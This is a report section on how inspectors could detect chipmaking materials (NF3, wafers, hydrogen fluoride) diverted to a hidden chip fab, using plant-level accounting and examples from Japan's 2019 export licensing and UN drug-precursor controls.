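### Cleaning gas at a display plant

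The large television-panel plant described earlier starts 120,000 sheets of glass a month, or about 14.3 million square meters a year. Chinese industry totals suggested displays use 40 to 80 grams of NF₃ per square meter. At the midpoint of 60 grams, the plant would need 856 tons of NF₃ a year.

Suppose it bought 990 tons and its stock grew by 14 tons. That leaves 120 tons unexplained, the same amount the reference fab needs. Whether this should worry the inspector depends on how accurately they know the 60-gram figure.

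| Source of the use-per-unit figure | Assumed error | Smallest detectable diversion | In reference fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| National average | 20% | 502 t | 4.2 |
| Average for plants of the same type | 7% | 176 t | 1.5 |
| Measurements at this plant | 3% | 75 t | 0.6 |

The 120 tons can't show diversion if the inspector has only the national average, because an honest plant that used 68 grams per square meter would look the same. The inspector needs measurements from the plant itself. Each deposition chamber is cleaned by running NF₃ at a set flow for a set time, and the machine normally records both. The inspector can add up those records to get the amount the plant actually used. Dividing past purchases by past output would be easier, but the resulting rate would include any NF₃ diverted in the past.

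If an inspector assumed the lowest plausible rate, 40 grams per square meter, to leave a cheat no slack, an honest plant that used 60 would appear to have lost 285 tons. Baker and colleagues describe the same problem in accounting for the work done by AI chips. If inspectors assume the chips run more efficiently than they do, honest operators cannot account for all the computing they supposedly did. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best efficiency achievable in practice and helping operators reach it. A display maker might welcome help using less gas, but probably not from someone who also inspects its competitors.

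### Wafers at a declared chip fab

Suppose a declared fab buys 50,000 wafers a month, processes 40,000 and sends 10,000 to the reference fab. The diverted wafers are 0.1 percent of world shipments but 20 percent of this fab's purchases. They equal 25 percent of its lawful use, so the inspector could detect them even with an error of 8.5 percent. With an error of 1 percent, the smallest detectable diversion would be about 14,000 wafers a year, and this fab would exceed that total in the second month of diversion.

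A fab that starts 40,000 wafers and gets working chips from 90 percent of the dies sells as many chips as one that starts 50,000 and gets 72 percent. An inspector who counted only chips could therefore mistake diverted materials for poor yield. Counting wafers at the end of the line, before they are cut into chips, avoids this problem because the count includes wafers with bad chips.

Fabs scrap some whole wafers, but if this fab blamed breakage for the missing 10,000 wafers, it would have to show about 1.3 tons of broken silicon every month, some of it with legible identifiers.

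Unfinished wafers are a larger source of honest error. If each wafer spends three months in the fab, 120,000 are on the line at any time. Slowing the line by a week would add about 9,000 more, and the inspector would see purchases without matching output. The slowdown widens the gap between purchases and output only once, though, while the diversion widens it by 10,000 wafers every month. After a year, a fab that claimed to have stockpiled the missing wafers would need to show 4,800 boxes of 25.

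This check finds wafers that leave the site, but not a site that converts part of its own production to advanced chips.

### Comparing one input with another

An inspector can also compare a plant's purchases of different inputs with each other, which requires no output figures. A display plant that makes more panels needs more glass, silane, ammonia and NF₃. If it buys 14 percent more NF₃ but no more glass, something other than panel production has changed.

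Purchases of other inputs can narrow down why a plant is buying more NF₃. A plant that deposits thicker films needs more NF₃ and more of the gases that form the films. The reference fab needs 120 tons of NF₃ a year but only about half a ton of silane. If a plant diverted both gases to that fab, its NF₃ purchases would rise noticeably but its silane purchases would hardly change.

New recipes can produce similar patterns for lawful reasons. EPA reports that LG Display replaced sulfur hexafluoride with NF₃ in some of its etching to reduce emissions. Those plants would have bought more NF₃ and less sulfur hexafluoride for the same amount of glass. Semiconductor Digest's *The impact of consumer demand for cutting-edge display technology* forecast that nitrous oxide use would rise from 5,000 tons in 2013 to 10,000 tons in 2017. Display makers were switching to a new type of transistor that needs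 more nitrous oxide but less silane and ammonia, so an inspector who tracked only nitrous oxide could have mistaken the switch for diversion.

| Cause | What rises | What stays level | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recipe | Some gases, while others may fall | Glass or wafers | Machine records from before and after |
| Poor yield | Glass or wafers, gases and acids together | Chips or panels sold | The scrap |
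| Stockpiling | Purchases, for a while | Use at the machines | A count of the warehouse |
| Resale | Purchases | Use at the machines | The next buyer's records |
| Diversion | Purchases of whatever the hidden fab needs | Use at the machines | Finding where the goods went |

Stockpiling, resale and diversion look alike in purchase records, so an inspector has to enter the warehouse or follow the goods, sometimes through several distributors in different countries.

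### When many plants each divert a little

A violator could take small amounts from several plants. If five declared fabs each processed 40,000 wafers a month and diverted 2,000, together they could supply the reference fab. Each would divert 5 percent of its lawful use, just below the 5.9 percent that an inspector could detect with a 2 percent error.

The inspector can respond by adding up the unexplained amounts from all five fabs. If the errors at different fabs are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the smallest detectable diversion for the five together is about 63,000 wafers a year, well below the 120,000 diverted. On the same assumptions, the inspector could still detect the diversion this way if the 120,000 wafers came from 18 fabs.

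However, it works much less well if every fab has the same error. If the inspector underestimated lawful scrap by the same percentage at all five fabs, the smallest detectable diversion across them would be about 141,000 wafers, more than the reference fab needs. Shared errors are even more likely with gases, since an inspector might apply one wrong use-per-unit figure to every plant of the same type.

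More accurate counting helps in both cases. If the error at each fab were 0.5 percent, the inspector could detect the diversion at individual fabs even if 17 of them shared it equally. An error that small is realistic for wafers, which carry identifiers and come in numbered boxes, but probably not for a gas that arrives in tankers and leaves through a chimney.

Spreading the diversion also means more people know about it. Baker and colleagues list supplier, finance and procurement staff among the employees who could expose hidden AI computing. Each plant involved would have its own staff in those jobs, along with drivers and warehouse workers.

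### Secrecy and cost

The use-per-unit figures an inspector needs are trade secrets. A competitor could work out how a chipmaker builds its transistors from its gas use at each step, and a rival supplier could learn whom to approach from a customer list.

Nuclear inspectors face similar objections. According to Baker, negotiators of nuclear agreements faced pressure to protect commercial secrets and limit disruption, yet many states accepted regular measurement of nuclear material at their declared sites. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which inspectors read the measuring devices' records on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner can open a random sample of the devices to check that they do nothing else. At a chip fab, a computer that both sides trust could protect secrets further by adding up the gas records and showing the inspector only the unexplained amount.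 The fab would still have to let someone check that the meters were accurate and that no pipe bypassed them.

Staff costs look manageable. SEMI's database covers 424 fabs and lines that process 300 mm wafers. If two inspectors spent three days at each of them four times a year, the visits would take about 10,200 working days a year. That would require 68 inspectors, each spending 150 days a year in the field. Inspecting display and solar plants and following up false alarms would require more. Installing and maintaining gas meters may cost more than the staff, so it would make sense to start with wafer counts and meter gases only at plants big enough to supply a hidden fab.

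### Japan's licensing of hydrogen fluoride

In July 2019, Japan began checking individual shipments of three chipmaking materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. Exporters had been able to cover many shipments with one license, but now needed one for each contract and had to tell the government who would use the material.

Hydrogen fluoride exports fell 83.7 percent from June to July, to 479 tons (The Japan Times, 2019). In December they rose to 794 tons, 838 times the November figure (Kwon, *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times*), so November exports must have been less than a ton.

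*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) estimates that the rule reduced Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8 percent, but it found no such fall for photoresist or polyimide. The rule covered less than 1 percent of those two materials, mainly EUV resist and polyimide for some new uses, according to *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019). That account comes from CISTEC, a Japanese export-control center, and largely defends the Japanese government. Makioka and Zhang used broad trade categories, so a fall in EUV resist alone might not have shown up.

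South Korean buyers turned to suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan, and much of the trade with Japan had not returned two years later. South Korea imported $66.9 million of chip-grade hydrogen fluoride from Japan in 2018 and $11.1 million in the first eleven months of 2021, according to Asia Economy's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*. If only one supplying country checks shipments, buyers can switch to suppliers in other countries.

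The suspicion behind the rule came from comparing exports with estimated use. Itsunori Onodera, a senior member of Japan's ruling party, said that for every 100 units of hydrogen fluoride exported, South Korean companies seemed to have used 70, and that Seoul had not explained the other 30. The Business Standard's *Japan says it won't discuss or retract SKorea export rules* reports that Onodera also raised the possibility of sensitive materials reaching North Korea and Iran through other countries.

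CISTEC's figures suggest a more ordinary explanation for part of the gap. In 2018, Japan sent about 36,800 tons of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, and South Korean chipmakers sent about 4,000 tons of it to their own fabs in China. An inspector who compared the imports only with chip production in South Korea would have found 11 percent unexplained, enough for about 22 reference fabs. South Korea had approved these transfers, but CISTEC says Japan's licenses did not allow them. If Onodera's 30 percent applied to all of that year's exports, the transfers would account for about a third of the gap.

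South Korea recorded 39,650 kg of hydrogen fluoride going to Japan, while Japan recorded only 120 kg arriving. The South Korean government eventually said the material was defective and had gone back to its maker. Customs offices may classify returned goods differently, which could explain the mismatch, but CISTEC considers the matter unresolved. The missing amount would supply the reference fab for about 80 days.

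Japan never published evidence that any hydrogen fluoride had reached North Korea. South Korea's industry minister said there was no sign that any had gone to a country under UN sanctions (Kim, 2019, *Japan's claims that key material gets funneled into N. Korea 'groundless'*). South Korea had found 156 unauthorized exports of sensitive goods since 2015, but said none involved North Korea (Reuters, *Japan, South Korea fail to mend dispute with frosty meeting*). South Korean officials said that when they asked about the "inappropriate" cases Japan had mentioned, Japanese officials told them the cases were unrelated to illegal shipments to a third country and gave no details (Inquirer, *S. Korea, Japan fail to resolve growing trade dispute*). Japan said it withheld details because they concerned individual companies' trade.

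The two governments were also arguing about compensation for wartime forced labor, and many South Koreans saw the rule as retaliation. The collapse in trade is therefore weak evidence of how much routine checks would reduce it. But the dispute shows why both sides need to trust whoever does the calculation. In April 2023, Japan's trade ministry examined South Korea's export controls on site, according to WorldECR's *Japan-South Korea discuss export control policy and diversions to 'countries of concern'* (2023). That July, the two countries signed a memorandum on cooperation, according to METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023).

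### Acetic anhydride and heroin

Drug regulators have checked shipments for decades without stopping trade. Exporting governments use an online system to tell importing governments about planned shipments of chemicals that can be used to make illegal drugs. They gave notice of more than 34,000 such shipments in 2025 (UN News, 2026). For comparison, delivering all the world's NF₃ in five-ton loads would take about 9,200 trips a year.

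One of these chemicals is acetic anhydride, which turns morphine into heroin and has many lawful uses, including making aspirin. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the UN's drug control body, counted 2,239 planned shipments of it in the year to November 2024, totaling about 800 million liters. Importing countries objected to 101 of them, mostly for administrative reasons.

The board estimates that Afghanistan's 2023 heroin production, which followed a 95 percent fall in opium production, needed between 12,000 and 67,000 liters, or at most 0.008 percent of that trade. Applying the same conversion rates to the 350 to 580 tons of heroin estimated for 2022 gives roughly 175,000 to 1 million liters, or 0.02 to 0.13 percent. *Let's work together to stop heroin being produced*, an older opinion piece in Hürriyet Daily News that cites UN estimates, puts the amount used for all heroin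 at 0.03 percent of world production. The reference fab's share of the world's wafers, 0.1 percent, is within the 2022 range.

Most known diversion of acetic anhydride came from trade within countries, which the export notices do not cover. In August 2024, thieves in the Netherlands took a tank holding 27,000 liters. Police recovered 15,000 liters and could not link the theft to a particular drug. The full tank might have been enough for all of Afghanistan's 2023 heroin production. An agreement on chip materials would have the same gap if it covered only exports.

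The system works better for chemicals with few lawful buyers. In the same year, governments reported planned exports of almost 30,000 liters of safrole, which can be used to make ecstasy. That was more than 100 times the amount in earlier years, and nearly all of it was going to one country that had never been a major importer. The board checked with the authorities that the shipment was legitimate. An unexpected order for EUV resist would stand out in the same way.

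INCB also has a version of the expected-use calculation. For chemicals used to make stimulants, countries estimate their "annual legitimate requirements", which exporters can compare with incoming orders. For common chemicals such as methylamine and hydrogen, INCB says closely monitoring all trade is not feasible, and advises governments to work with industry to spot suspicious orders.

A hidden fab would give suppliers more chances to do that because it would need regular deliveries, whereas one stolen tank can supply a heroin laboratory for a year.
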